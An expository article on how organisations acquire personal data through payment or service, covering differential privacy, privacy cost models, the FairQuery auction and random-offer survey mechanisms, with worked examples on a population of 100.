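# Paying people for their data or relying on the service they get in return

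## How data are obtained from people, and how the cost to them is measured

Many organisations need data from people who would, to varying degrees, rather keep those data private. A hospital wants to know what share of its patients have stopped taking a drug, a streaming service trains a recommendation model on what its customers watch, and a census bureau counts residents by age and race. Economists and computer scientists treat this as an exchange between a *collector*, the organisation that wants to learn from the data, and *providers*, the people whose data it seeks, and they ask what the collector has to give in return.

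A hospital that needs to know only what share of its patients have stopped taking a drug could find out in three ways. It can pay every patient who answers. It can offer no money and rely on patients' interest in the result, since doctors who know how often people stop taking a drug can prescribe it better. Or it can check its pharmacy records without asking anyone.

Companies were already using both money and services to obtain data when formal study of the subject began. *Selling Privacy at Auction* (Ghosh and Roth, 2011) notes that brokers such as Mint.com and Bynamite paid users for access to their information, while Yahoo, Microsoft, Google and Facebook in effect bought it with something other than money. What these users received is an *intrinsic benefit*, meaning a gain from the service or the result itself. A *pooled benefit* comes from everyone's data together. *Optimal Data Acquisition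 with Privacy-Aware Agents* (Cummings, Elzayn and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of patients with a rare disease who join a study in the hope of a treatment that would help them. A *personal benefit* comes from the provider's own data, as when a viewer's watch history leads to better suggestions for that viewer. People who refuse to share their data may still receive a pooled benefit, such as the treatment, but they lose any personal benefit that depended on that data.

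Collecting data by default removes people's decision about whether to share them, or at least hides it. Hsu, Gaboardi and colleagues (2014), in *Differential Privacy*, note that a website's server can record a visit without the visitor noticing. They treat this case separately because the usual theory assumes that people decide freely whether to take part. Pai and Roth (2013), in *Privacy and Mechanism Design*, by contrast, count search logs and browsing histories as data that people exchange for payment in the form of a "free" service. That description seems fair only if the visitor knew about the recording and could have refused it.

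Data also differ in whether someone has to produce them on request. For *made-to-order* data, such as survey answers or labelled photographs, somebody spends time or money on each item. *Fair Data-Exchange Mechanisms* (2026) models this as a constant cost per sample, with free copies for any number of recipients. *By-product data*, such as a watch history or a pharmacy record, exist before any collector asks for them. The provider has no production cost to recover and mainly stands to lose privacy by sharing, and most of the theory concentrates on that loss.

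### Differential privacy

A cost needs a unit, and the usual one is *differential privacy*, a definition that Cynthia Dwork and colleagues published in 2006. Picture two datasets, x and x′, that are identical except for the entry of one person. A randomised procedure M is ε-differentially private for that person if, for every such pair and every set O of possible outputs,

Pr[M(x) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x′) ∈ O].

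One person's data can change the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε, so a smaller ε means more privacy. At ε = 0, the output does not depend on that person's data. At ε = 0.1, their data can make a result at most about 10.5 per cent more likely, and at ε = 1, at most about 2.7 times as likely.

Hsu and colleagues interpret this as a limit on how much taking part can raise the probability of a bad event. Suppose someone who stays out of a medical study faces a 2 per cent chance that her insurer will raise her premium. If she joins a study with ε = 0.1, the chance rises to at most about 2.2 per cent. The guarantee limits only this increase, so her premium may still go up. Because the limit is a ratio, it gives less protection against events that were already likely. Nobody can weaken the guarantee by processing the output further, whatever else they know. Privacy losses add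 up, so k analyses of the same data, each with ε, together satisfy the definition with kε.

The standard way to meet the definition is the *Laplace mechanism*. The collector computes the statistic and adds random noise from a Laplace distribution (symmetric, with a sharp peak at zero). The scale of the noise is the statistic's *sensitivity*, the most that one person's entry could change it, divided by ε. Hsu and colleagues use the example of the share of smokers among N people. One record can change that share by at most 1/N, so the noise has scale 1/(Nε). With 100 people and ε = 0.1, the noise has a standard deviation of 14 percentage points, which hides most of what the hospital wants to know. With 10,000 people and the same ε, the standard deviation is 0.14 points.

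### The weighted average with noise

Much of the work on acquiring private data uses one estimator. Provider i holds a number x_i, scaled so that the possible values span a range of length 1; a yes/no answer coded as 1 or 0 fits. The collector computes

μ̂ = Σ w_i·x_i + Z,

where the weights w_i are non-negative and add up to 1, and Z is Laplace noise of scale 1/η. The collector chooses both the weights and η, and a larger η means less noise. (Some authors write η for the scale itself, the inverse of this one.) A change in x_i moves the average by at most w_i, so w_i is the sensitivity to person i, and dividing it by the noise scale gives that person's privacy loss:

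ε_i = w_i·η.

With one draw of noise, the collector can give people different amounts of privacy by weighting some people's data less. Because the weights add up to 1, the individual privacy losses add up to η, and the noise in the result depends only on that total. *Optimal and Differentially Private Data Acquisition* (Fallah, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) shows that, for given limits on each person's loss (none above 1), a well-chosen estimator of this form has a worst-case error within a logarithmic factor of the best possible.

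If the x_i are independent draws from a population with variance σ², the estimator is right on average and its expected squared error equals its variance:

Var(μ̂) = σ²·Σw_i² + 2/η².

The first term is sampling error. It equals σ²/n when all n weights are equal and is larger when they are unequal, because the result then depends more heavily on fewer people. The second term is the variance of the Laplace noise added to protect privacy, which is twice the square of the noise's scale. Giving more weight to people who mind less about privacy lets the collector raise η without upsetting the others. This reduces the second term but increases the sampling error.

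This assumes that providers trust the collector to hold the raw data and add noise once, at the end, which is called *central* privacy. Under *local* privacy, each provider adds noise before sharing anything. This requires no trust but makes estimates from small samples very noisy. *Data Sharing with Endogenous Choices over Differential Privacy Levels* (Bassily, Donahue and colleagues, 2026) gives the variance this noise adds to an equal-weight average as (2/n²)·Σ1/ε_i². For 100 people at ε = 0.1, that is 2, compared with 0.02 under central privacy. A variance of 2 is too large to be useful for estimating a share, which must lie between 0 and 1.

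### From privacy loss to cost

The *privacy cost* expresses ε in money. Provider i loses c_i·ε_i, where the cost rate c_i varies from person to person. Ghosh and Roth justify this form by considering every event that might happen to a person in future and how much she cares about each one. The published result may influence these events in unforeseeable ways, but later processing cannot weaken the guarantee, so using her data changes the probability of each event by a factor of at most e^ε. Her expected future utility can therefore change by at most (e^ε − 1) times its current level. For small ε, e^ε − 1 is close to ε, so the loss can be written as a rate times ε, where the rate represents the expected utility she has at stake.

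*Privacy-Aware Mechanism Design* (2011) treats the linear formula only as a conservative upper bound on a person's cost, and Pai and Roth agree that there is little support for treating the bound as the exact cost. The exact relationship between cost and ε affects how the total cost changes with the size of the survey. Suppose a collector fixes η, and with it the noise, and recruits n people with equal weights, so that each person's ε is η/n. If costs are linear, the total is η times the average rate, however many people join. If costs rise with the square of ε, which Ghosh and Roth's framework also permits, the total shrinks in proportion to 1/n, and a large enough survey costs almost nothing. *Buying Private Data without Verification* (2014), by Ghosh, Ligett and colleagues, reaches a similar conclusion for costs that depend on the outcome the collector actually publishes, and so usually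 fall below the linear bound. The cost of its survey goes to zero as the population grows.

The linear approximation also needs ε to be small. Ghosh and Roth consider only values below 1, but deployed systems often use larger ones. *A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data* (2025) lists 2.64 per user per day for Google's COVID-19 mobility reports and 16 for Apple's QuickType suggestions. The US Census Bureau reported 19.61 for its 2020 redistricting data. Read literally, that is hardly a limit at all, because e^19.61 is more than 300 million. In *Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees via Operationally Equivalent ε*, Terada, Ito and colleagues (2026) attribute much of the alarm over this figure to a conversion. The Bureau used a related guarantee suited to another kind of noise, then restated it as a single ε with a tiny allowance for failure. Against an attacker who accepts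 false alarms 5 per cent of the time, the original guarantee is as strong as ordinary differential privacy with ε of about 2.9. Even that is far outside the range where the linear formula follows from the theory, because at ε = 3 the upper bound e^ε − 1 is about 19, more than six times the linear value.

Linear cost has nonetheless remained the standard assumption, and Bassily and colleagues still use it in 2026. It is best treated as a workable convention for small ε. Gary Howarth of NIST, the US standards institute, said of its 2025 guidelines on differential privacy that there is "no simple answer" to balancing privacy with usefulness. A cost rate at least gives the people whose data are used a say in that balance.

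### Joining, and telling the truth

A provider who is free to refuse will join only if doing so leaves her no worse off. This is the *participation constraint*, also called individual rationality. Write p_i for her payment, b_i for her intrinsic benefit and o_i for what she would have if she stayed out. Then she joins when

p_i + b_i − c_i·ε_i ≥ o_i.

Ghosh and Roth set b_i and o_i to zero, which leaves p_i ≥ c_i·ε_i, and *Privacy as Commodity* (2026) uses the same condition. Cummings and colleagues instead drop the payment and let b_i grow as the variance of the estimate falls. In Fallah and colleagues' model, people who don't join can still make an estimate from their own data alone, with variance σ². None of these models includes a privacy cost for people who stay out, which is a simplification. In *The Privacy Paradox and Optimal Bias-Variance Trade-offs in Data Acquisition* (2021), a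 person who refuses still loses some privacy because her friends' data reveal something about her.

The collector cannot see c_i, and asking invites exaggeration. Suppose it promises to reimburse everyone's stated cost. A provider with a rate of 1 who claims a rate of 4 then receives 0.40 for a loss of 0.10 at ε = 0.1, and keeps the difference. A *truthful mechanism* is a rule for payments and privacy levels under which no such lie pays:

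p_i(truth) − c_i·ε_i(truth) ≥ p_i(lie) − c_i·ε_i(lie).

Ghosh and Roth require honest reporting to be each provider's best choice whatever the other providers report. Fallah and colleagues require only that it be the best choice on average when the others are honest.

Both papers assume that people can lie about their cost but not about their data. Such data are *verifiable*, meaning that the provider can withhold them but not falsify them. Ghosh and Roth have in mind a medical fact that a hospital already holds or that a blood test would show. By-product data are often close to verifiable, since a viewing log, for example, records what the account played. People can falsify survey answers, so Ghosh, Ligett and colleagues drop the assumption. Their example is a researcher who asks university professors whether they have AIDS.

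### A population of 100

Suppose 100 people each have a yes/no answer. Half have a low cost rate of 1 (say, one dollar per unit of ε) and half have a high rate of 4. We assume the variance σ² of an answer is 1/4, the maximum for a yes/no answer, which occurs when the population splits evenly. The collector sets η = 10, so the noise adds 2/100 = 0.02 to the variance under each of the three ways of weighting people compared here.

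| Weights | ε, low-cost half | ε, high-cost half | Total privacy cost | Variance | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all 100 | 0.10 | 0.10 | $25 | 0.0225 | 0.150 |
| Four to one in favour of the low-cost half | 0.16 | 0.04 | $16 | 0.0234 | 0.153 |
| Low-cost half only | 0.20 | 0 | $10 | 0.0250 | 0.158 |

Dropping the reluctant half cuts the total cost by 60 per cent and barely changes the accuracy. Cyffers and Ziani (2026), in *Limits of Personalizing Differential Privacy Budgets*, find something similar for populations with two privacy levels, although they start from fixed limits on ε rather than cost rates. Their simple rule either discards the people with the strictest limits or keeps everyone, and gives all who remain the same ε. Its squared error is at most four times that of the best individually chosen weights.

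The table is optimistic for the collector in two ways. First, it lists what providers lose, and a collector who cannot observe the rates will generally have to pay more than that. Under the naive promise to reimburse stated costs, for instance, the first row would cost $40 once the low-cost half had learned to claim a rate of 4. Second, it assumes that reluctant people answer like everyone else. If 70 per cent of the high-cost half would say yes and only 30 per cent of the low-cost half, the true share is 50 per cent, but the cheapest plan's estimates would centre on 30 per cent. Reducing the noise would not correct this error.

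### Two research traditions

Most of the literature assumes that the collector has to pay. Ghosh and Roth made this assumption when they designed the first auction for private data. *Prior-free Data Acquisition for Accurate Statistical Estimation* (2018) describes earlier models in which providers neither gain nor lose from the estimate and reveal their data only for money, and *JSAM* (2026) applies the idea to federated learning, where a model trains on data that stay on people's own devices. A smaller group of papers assumes that providers want the result. Cummings and colleagues rely on the service alone, with no payments. Bassily and colleagues use neither payments nor an outside collector. Their participants pool data among themselves, and only those who share see the estimate. Fallah and colleagues combine the two approaches, with users who value accuracy and can also receive money.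 Which assumption is right depends on whether people have a stake in the estimate. Someone with a rare disease plausibly does, but someone answering an advertiser's questions about smoking probably does not, so the advertiser has little to offer them except money.

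## The case for paying: auctions that buy enough privacy for a target accuracy

The case for paying people for their data began as a complaint about who owns their records. In *Markets and Privacy* (1993, final version 1996), Laudon observed that American organisations traded credit files and purchase histories as the property of whoever had gathered them, while the people in the files had at most an "interest" in them and received nothing. Laudon compared this with pollution. A chemical plant that does not pay for the paint its fumes strip from nearby cars sells its chemicals too cheaply and makes too many of them. Likewise, a company that buys a mailing list does not compensate people for the hours they lose to junk mail and unwanted calls, so it uses more personal information than it would if it bore the full cost.

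Laudon's remedy was a National Information Market, which would be the only legal way for an organisation to pass on personal information for a purpose other than the original one. A credit card company could still consult a customer's payment history before authorising her next purchase. If a credit bureau wanted the same history, the card company would have to sell it on the market, in a basket of perhaps 1,000 people, and part of the price would go into an account in each person's name. Laudon wanted a fixed minimum for that share, with people free to ask for more or stay out altogether. Agents called information fiduciaries would manage the sales for people who lacked the time, much as banks manage deposits.

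Companies that collected personal data argued that a single name and address is worth nothing until somebody compiles it with others. Laudon (1997), in *Extensions to the Theory of Markets and Privacy*, answered that a thief who repairs and repaints a stolen car adds value to it without becoming its owner. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a card company helps create the record of a purchase, while the thief did not help build the car. Laudon admitted in a note to the 1993 paper that he had avoided the question of who owns information about a transaction.

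He also had to answer privacy advocates, who feared that the poor would sell their privacy. He expected prices to be too low to tempt many poor people, and the rich to ask too much or withdraw. Having so few sellers suits someone who mainly wants to reduce the use of personal information, but it doesn't help a hospital that needs an accurate count. He had no method for setting the price either, and still listed this as an open research question in 1997.

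### Data as labour

A second argument for payment starts from the opposite worry, that companies get too little of the data that matter most. *Should We Treat Data as Labor?* (Arrieta Ibarra, Goff and colleagues, 2018) describes the exchange of free data for free services as a barter that gives nobody a reason to supply better data, because a user gets the same search engine whether her data are valuable or worthless. Companies then pay online workers to label material those workers know little about, or persuade people who do know to help for free, as the language-learning service Duolingo has done with translations. Workplace data could make AI more productive, but they mostly stay inside firms that will not share them without payment.

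Their other complaint is about who gets the money. Facebook, Google and Microsoft had market values similar to or greater than Walmart's, with a tenth to a hundredth of its workforce. The group roughly estimated that labour's share of income at these companies was a small fraction of the usual 60 to 70 per cent. If companies treated data as the product of their users' work, more of the gains would go to users. Arrieta Ibarra and colleagues thought data work could make up a significant part of national income, citing forecasts that AI might automate as many as half of all jobs.

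The two arguments are compatible because they concern different kinds of data. Laudon predicts too much data use at a price of zero because he was writing about by-product data that organisations pass around without asking, where only a price would limit use. Arrieta Ibarra and colleagues predict too little because they care most about data that take skill or effort, which people have no reason to supply unpaid.

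In a commentary for the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, the group blames the zero price of data on monopsony, a market in which one buyer or a few have most of the power. Such buyers keep the price they pay low and buy less. The evidence comes from estimates of supply elasticity, the percentage by which supply grows when pay rises by 1 per cent. Experiments that varied pay at random on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a market for small online tasks, found elasticities well below 1. The group's own estimates for a Microsoft programme that gave people loyalty points for Bing searches were lower still.

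In the textbook model, a monopsonist that faces a supply elasticity of e pays a fraction e/(1 + e) of what the last item is worth to it. At an elasticity of 0.1, it pays one eleventh. This strongly supports the claim that users get a poor share, but it is weaker support for the claim that they supply too little, because at the same constant elasticity an elevenfold rise in pay would bring in only about 27 per cent more data. However, both estimates measure the volume of routine activity, and the group hopes payment would draw out skilled work that users do not offer today.

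Since no single user has much bargaining power, Arrieta Ibarra and colleagues look to competition, regulation and a "data labor union" that could control access to its members' data and call a strike. *Labor as Capital* (Cullen, Li and Li, 2025) gives a reason to prefer the union to individual sales, at least for workers whose knowledge trains their employer's AI. In its model, workers who own their data individually stop withholding what they know, but each worker's data strengthen the firm's bargaining position against the others, and all may end up worse off. Collective ownership avoids this problem and gives the best overall outcome.

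### The least privacy an accurate estimate can use

Neither argument settles how much a collector should buy, from whom, or at what price. Ghosh and Roth answered all three questions for one simple task. A hospital holds a verifiable yes/no answer for each of n people, and the collector wants to know how many answers are yes. An estimate is accurate to within t if, for every possible set of answers, the chance that it misses the true count by t or more is at most one in three.

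Their central theorem states that, for any α between 0 and 1, an estimate accurate to within αn/4 requires an ε of at least 1/(αn) from at least (1 − α)n of the n people. With 100 people and α = 0.2, an estimate accurate to within 5 people requires an ε of at least 0.05 from at least 80 of them.

1. Suppose fewer than (1 − α)n people have an ε of 1/(αn) or more. Then more than αn people have a smaller ε.
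2. Divide those people by their answer. At least one of the two groups, say the people who answered no, has more than αn/2 members.
3. Imagine a second dataset in which αn/2 of these people answer yes instead. The true count is now higher by αn/2. When several people's answers change, their individual limits multiply, so their values of ε add up. The sum here is less than (αn/2) × 1/(αn) = 1/2, and the probability of any result can change by a factor of at most e^(1/2), about 1.65.
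4. On the original data, the estimate lands within αn/4 of the true count at least two times in three. On the second dataset, it must therefore land in that same interval with a probability of at least 0.667/1.65, or about 0.40. But every number in the interval is more than αn/4 away from the new true count. The estimate is wrong on the second dataset more than one time in three, which contradicts the assumption that it was accurate.

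The lower bound on payment follows from the participation constraint. Each of these people must receive at least her privacy cost, and the cheapest possibility is that they are the (1 − α)n people with the lowest rates. With people in order of cost rate, so that c_1 ≤ c_2 ≤ … ≤ c_n,

total payment ≥ Σ c_i/(αn), summed over the first (1 − α)n people.

In the population of 100 from the previous section, where half have a rate of 1 and half a rate of 4, accuracy to within 5 people costs at least (50 × 1 + 30 × 4) × 0.05 = $8.50. A collector who doesn't know everyone's rate would generally have to pay more, because the bound leaves out the cost of getting people to be honest about their rates.

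If everybody has the same rate c, the bound simplifies to c(1 − α)/α, which does not depend on n. At a rate of 1, a count accurate to within 5 per cent of the population costs at least $4 in total, and one accurate to within 1 per cent costs at least $24, whether the hospital has 100 patients or 100,000. The minimum average payment per patient therefore falls as the population grows.

The theorem requires data from nearly everybody because it allows for the worst case. In the earlier comparison of weights, the collector could ignore the reluctant half with little loss of accuracy, but only because everyone's answers came from the same distribution. Ghosh and Roth make no such assumption, so the people left out might all have answered differently from the rest. Random sampling does not avoid the bound, because anyone who might be selected could influence the published result and so has an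 ε above zero.

### FairQuery

Ghosh and Roth also show that buying the minimum is nearly enough. A collector that buys an ε of 1/(αn) from exactly (1 − α)n people, and nothing from the others, can produce an estimate accurate to within about 1.6αn. That error is about 6.4 times the lower bound. They describe the gap as a small constant factor, but it matters a good deal in a small survey.

The result makes the design problem much simpler, because the collector only has to choose the number of sellers, k, and each seller gives up the same amount of privacy, 1/(n − k). Ghosh and Roth designed the FairQuery auction for a collector with a fixed budget B. With linear costs, it has four steps.

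1. Each provider states a cost rate, and the collector sorts the providers from cheapest to dearest.
2. The collector finds the largest k for which c_k/(n − k) ≤ B/k. The left side is the privacy cost of the dearest seller and the right side is an equal share of the budget. Each extra seller raises the left side, because less noise means a larger ε for everyone, and lowers the right side.
3. The collector adds up the k sellers' answers, counts each of the other n − k people as one half, and adds Laplace noise of scale n − k. Counting people as one half limits the error from leaving them out to (n − k)/2.
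4. Each seller receives the smaller of B/k and c_{k+1}/(n − k). The second amount is what the cheapest excluded person would lose by selling the same ε. Everyone else receives nothing.

The auction is truthful because a provider's stated rate can affect whether she sells but cannot raise her payment. A seller who overstates her rate either keeps selling on the same terms or drops out and loses her profit, and understating it changes nothing. An excluded provider could get in by understating her rate, but the payment would not exceed her true cost. It would be at most her share of the budget, which was already too small to cover her cost, or the cost of a provider who is no more expensive than she is.

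The same argument works for nonlinear costs, provided that people who mind a small loss of privacy more than others do also mind a large loss more. The requirements that FairQuery meets are still in use. *Privacy as Commodity* imposes truthfulness, the participation constraint and a fixed budget on an auction for federated learning, and also requires that providers have no reason to misstate the ε they are willing to give up.

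Among truthful, envy-free auctions that satisfy the participation constraint and buy the same ε from every seller, none gives a more accurate result than FairQuery for the same budget, whatever people's costs are. Ghosh and Roth call an auction envy-free if no provider would prefer another's combination of payment and privacy loss, so sellers who give up the same ε must receive the same payment. To add one more seller, the collector would have to pay her at least c_{k+1}/(n − k − 1), which is more than B/(k + 1) because k was the largest number that passed the test in step 2. The collector would then have to pay all k + 1 sellers that amount to keep the auction envy-free, and the total would exceed B.

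A collector with a fixed accuracy target and no fixed budget can use a simpler version of the auction. It works out the number of people, k, whose data it needs, buys from the k cheapest, and pays each of them the cost of the next-cheapest person. This costs no more than any other envy-free auction that meets the same target. It is less clear whether envy-free auctions are the right comparison, and Ghosh and Roth leave that question open.

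### The auction with 100 people

The same 100 people show what the rule does with a small budget and a larger one.

| | Budget of $4 | Budget of $36 |
|---|---|---|
| Sellers | 50 (all low-cost) | 90 (50 low-cost, 40 high-cost) |
| ε per seller | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Payment per seller | $0.08 | $0.40 |
| Privacy cost of a low-cost seller | $0.02 | $0.10 |
| Privacy cost of a high-cost seller | no sale | $0.40 |
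| Total privacy cost | $1 | $21 |
| Total information rent | $3 | $15 |
| Scale of the noise | 50 people | 10 people |
| Standard deviation of the noise | 71 people | 14 people |

With a $4 budget, the 50th seller passes the test easily, since her privacy cost of 1/50, or $0.02, is below her budget share of 4/50, or $0.08. The 51st seller has a rate of 4, so she fails: her privacy cost would be 4/49, or about $0.082, and her budget share only 4/51, or about $0.078. If she got in by claiming a rate of 1, she would lose about a third of a cent. With a $36 budget, the 90th seller only just passes, because her privacy cost of 4/10 and her budget share of 36/90 are both $0.40.

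The low-cost sellers profit from both auctions. In the second, each receives $0.40 for a loss worth $0.10 to them, an information rent of $0.30. The collector cannot offer them less, because they would then claim to be high-cost. If it knew in advance how cost rates were distributed, it could design a rule that reduces the rent. Someone who regards data as labour might not want the rent reduced, since it is the part of the payment that leaves providers better off than if they had refused.

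The $4 auction also shows that an auction can be optimal within its class and still give a poor estimate. One time in three, the noise alone is about 55 people or more. A collector who published 50 without asking anybody would never be wrong by more than 50, and would save $4. Even the $36 auction guarantees only that the estimate is within about 16 people of the truth two times in three.

### Practical objections

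Aperjis and Huberman (2012), in *A Market for Unbiased Private Data*, object that FairQuery asks people to state a cost that few of them know, and that buying from most of the population is too expensive. In their alternative, an intermediary sells the raw records of a random sample, and people choose between payment plans instead of naming a price. Suppose a buyer wants 200 people out of 1,000, half of whom would want at least $10 while the other half would accept anything. Offering everyone in the sample $10 would cost $2,000. Instead, the intermediary lets each of the 1,000 people choose between receiving $10 only if selected and receiving $1 whether or not they are selected.

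People who need $10 to share their data should choose the first plan. People who do not mind sharing would get $2 on average from that plan, but those who dislike risk enough will take the certain $1 from the second. If half of the 1,000 choose the second plan, the expected bill falls to $1,500, or $7.50 per record. The sample is still random, because the choice of plan does not affect anyone's chance of selection.

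The saving depends entirely on people being cautious about sums of a few dollars. The comparison with FairQuery is also uneven, because the two schemes measure privacy loss differently. Aperjis and Huberman count a loss only for the 200 people whose full records the buyer sees. In FairQuery, Ghosh and Roth count a small loss for everyone who could influence a noisy total, and the buyer sees nobody's record. FairQuery compensates people for the use of their answers but not for what their stated cost rates reveal, and Ghosh and Roth prove that no auction can cover both if those rates have no upper limit.

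### Unequal weights

FairQuery weights everyone's answer equally, which suits a count but not a recommendation. A streaming service predicting how a new viewer would rate a film gives more weight to ratings from viewers who resemble her. *Privacy Auctions for Recommender Systems* (Dandekar, Fawaz and Ioannidis, 2011) extends the auction to sums of the form Σ w_i·x_i, where x_i is a person's private rating and w_i is a publicly known weight reflecting this resemblance. Several standard prediction methods have this form, including nearest-neighbour averages and ridge regression. An accurate prediction requires people with large weights to give up more privacy than people with small ones, so a single ε for all sellers no longer works.

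In their auction, privacy loss is proportional to weight. Let W be the total weight of everyone in the database, ignoring signs, and S_k the total weight of the k cheapest people. The collector finds the largest k for which c_k/(W − S_k) ≤ B/S_k. It replaces the excluded ratings with the midpoint of the rating scale and adds noise in proportion to the excluded weight, so that

ε_i = |w_i|/(W − S_k).

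Each seller receives |w_i| times the smaller of B/S_k and c_{k+1}/(W − S_k), so everyone gets the same price per unit of weight. If all the weights are 1, this is FairQuery.

The rule needs one exception, because the cheapest people may have so little combined weight that their data are almost useless. If the person with the largest weight outweighs all the other would-be sellers combined, the collector buys from her alone, at a price that gives her no reason to lie. Her ε is then her weight divided by the combined weight of everyone else in the database. If she outweighs all of them together, ε exceeds 1, where the linear cost formula is not reliable.

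Dandekar and colleagues compare their auction with a collector who knows everyone's cost rate and pays exactly that, a more demanding standard than envy-free auctions. Their auction always buys at least one fifth of the weight this collector could buy with the same budget. When all weights are equal, as in FairQuery, the guarantee is one half, and no truthful auction of this type can guarantee more. In the population of 100, the fully informed collector would buy from 68 people with $4, compared with the auction's 50, and from 93 with $36, compared with the auction's 90.

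These guarantees cover only the amount of data bought. The error can be much worse than they suggest, because the noise depends on how much data the collector leaves out. With $36, FairQuery buys from 97 per cent as many people as the informed collector but needs noise of scale 10 instead of 7. If the informed collector could buy from 98 people, a guarantee of one half would ensure purchases from only 49, with noise of scale 51 instead of 2. How far a real auction falls short depends on how cost rates vary across the population. Dandekar and colleagues, like Ghosh and Roth, assume that the collector knows nothing about this variation in advance.

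## Buying the most accuracy from a fixed budget when individual costs are hidden

FairQuery suits a collector who knows nothing about what privacy is worth to people, but many collectors know a little more. For example, earlier surveys may show that about half of a hospital's patients will sell a record for $1 and the rest for $4, even though nobody can tell which patients are which. A collector who knows this can get more accuracy from the same budget.

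In the models that use it, a provider sells her whole record or nothing, so her cost c_i is a sum of money per record, not a rate multiplied by ε. The data are verifiable, and her cost may be related to her answer in any way.

Buying only the cheapest data is therefore risky. In the earlier example, where 30 per cent of the low-cost half and 70 per cent of the high-cost half would answer yes, a collector who offers everyone $1 would get estimates centred on 30 per cent instead of 50. Roth and Schoenebeck (*Conducting Truthful Surveys, Cheaply*, 2012) observe that any fixed price below the highest cost in the population biases the sample. A price above that cost removes the bias but is unaffordable if somebody wants $1 million to take part.

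Survey statisticians have a remedy, the *Horvitz–Thompson estimator*. The collector buys from everyone with some probability, which can be lower for people who cost more, and gives each answer a weight equal to the inverse of that probability. If A(c_i) is the probability of buying from a person with cost c_i, and S is the set of people who end up selling,

θ̂ = (1/n) · Σ x_i / A(c_i), summed over the people in S.

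If the collector buys from high-cost people one time in four, it counts each of their answers four times. In general, it buys person i's answer x_i with probability A(c_i) and counts it as x_i/A(c_i), so person i contributes x_i on average. The estimate is therefore right on average however costs and answers are related, and no other linear function of the purchased answers is. The method fails only for people from whom the collector never buys, because it has no answers from them to weight. The weights also add noise, since an answer bought one time in a hundred counts for a hundred people.

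### Random offers

The collector still has to buy with the right probabilities from people whose costs it cannot see. In Roth and Schoenebeck's solution, it asks each person for her cost, draws a price for her at random, and buys her answer at that price only if it is at least her stated cost. As in FairQuery, her stated cost can affect whether she sells but cannot raise the price, so she gains nothing by lying. The collector needs the stated cost to weight her answer, because a person who sells for $4 could have any cost up to $4.

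Roth and Schoenebeck prove that no truthful rule of this kind can do better than random price offers. Under any such rule, the probability of buying a person's data cannot rise with their cost. One condition stops a low-cost person from imitating a high-cost one, and another stops the reverse. Adding the two cancels the payments and leaves an inequality that rules out a higher probability for the high-cost person. Random prices can reproduce any schedule of probabilities that never rises with cost, at the same expected payment, so the collector only has to decide how often to offer each price.

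The best schedule depends on the *virtual cost*, which is a person's own cost plus the extra rent that buying from her obliges the collector to pay to cheaper people. To buy more often from people with a cost of $4, the collector must offer $4 more often, and people with a cost of $1 accept those offers too. The difference is their information rent. If F(c) is the share of people with a cost of at most c, and f(c) is the density at c, the virtual cost is

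φ(c) = c + F(c)/f(c),

and the best probability of buying is

A(c) = √(α/φ(c)),

where the collector sets α so that the expected payments use up the budget. The square root balances two effects of A. Spending on a person grows in proportion to φ·A, while her contribution to the variance grows in proportion to 1/A, so the total is smallest when A is proportional to 1/√φ. Somebody with four times the virtual cost sells half as often. The formula applies where virtual cost rises with cost. Where it doesn't, the collector uses one probability for a whole range of costs.

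### Pooling the cheapest sellers

Roth and Schoenebeck minimise an approximation to the worst-case variance that can be off by as much as 1/n. Chen, Immorlica and colleagues (2017), in *Optimal Data Acquisition for Statistical Estimation*, solve the problem exactly by treating it as a game. The collector chooses the probabilities, and an imaginary opponent decides which people answer yes so as to make the estimate as unreliable as possible. If a share π_t of the population has cost c_t, and a share q_t of those people answer yes, then

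n · Var(θ̂) = Σ π_t·q_t/A_t − (Σ π_t·q_t)².

In the solution, everyone whose cost is below some threshold has the same probability of selling, and above it the probability falls with the square root of virtual cost, as before. This *pooling* occurs because the collector gains nothing by buying more often from the very cheapest people than from the next cheapest. In the worst case, the yes answers would be concentrated among the people it buys from less often. The pool grows with the budget, from nobody when the budget is very small to everybody when it is large enough. Cummings and colleagues find a similar pattern in the weights when people join for the service and receive no money.

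Chen and colleagues illustrate the rule with a health agency that wants to know a population's average weight. Half the people would step on a scale for nothing, a quarter have a cost of $4 and a quarter a cost of $8, and the agency can spend $7 per person on average. It offers everyone a choice between being weighed for $7.20 and a four-in-five chance of being weighed for $8. People with a cost of $0 do better with the first option, and people with a cost of $4 are indifferent and take it. Only people with a cost of $8 prefer the second, since $7.20 is less than their cost. The agency multiplies their recorded weights by 5/4 to make up for those who aren't weighed. It doesn't need to ask people their costs because it can learn enough from their choices.

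The method extends to linear regression if people's costs are related only to the outcome and not to characteristics such as age and height. In that case, the best rule may also pool people with intermediate costs.

### One hundred people and $75

Suppose that 50 people have a cost of $1 per record, 50 have a cost of $4, and the collector can spend $75. The virtual cost is $1 for the low-cost half, because nobody is cheaper, and $7 for the high-cost half. Each additional expected purchase from a high-cost person costs $4, plus $3 in rent to a low-cost person, because there is one low-cost person for every high-cost person and both receive the same offer.

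| | Costs known | Costs hidden, same probabilities | Costs hidden, budget kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of buying, low-cost half | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| Probability of buying, high-cost half | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Expected records | 37.5 | 37.5 | 28 |
| Expected payment | $75 | $112.50 | $75 |
| Of which information rent | $0 | $37.50 | $23 |
| Worst-case standard error | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.19 |

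In the middle column, the collector offers $4 a quarter of the time, $1 a quarter of the time and nothing otherwise. Low-cost people accept both prices, so they receive $2.50 on average for a record that costs them $1. In the last column, the collector keeps to the $75 budget by making the $4 offer only 16 per cent of the time. Hidden costs therefore raise the standard error by about 30 per cent. In the example where the true figure is 50 per cent, estimates under this last plan centre on 50 with the weights, but would centre on 41 if the collector took an unweighted average of the answers it bought.

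The 0.19 exaggerates the difficulty because it comes from an odd worst case in which everybody answers yes. Anyone who saw only yes answers would report 100 per cent, but the Horvitz–Thompson estimate varies with the number of people who happen to sell and can exceed 100 per cent. Offering $4 each to 18 people chosen at random and taking a plain average would cost $72 and give a standard error of at most 0.118.

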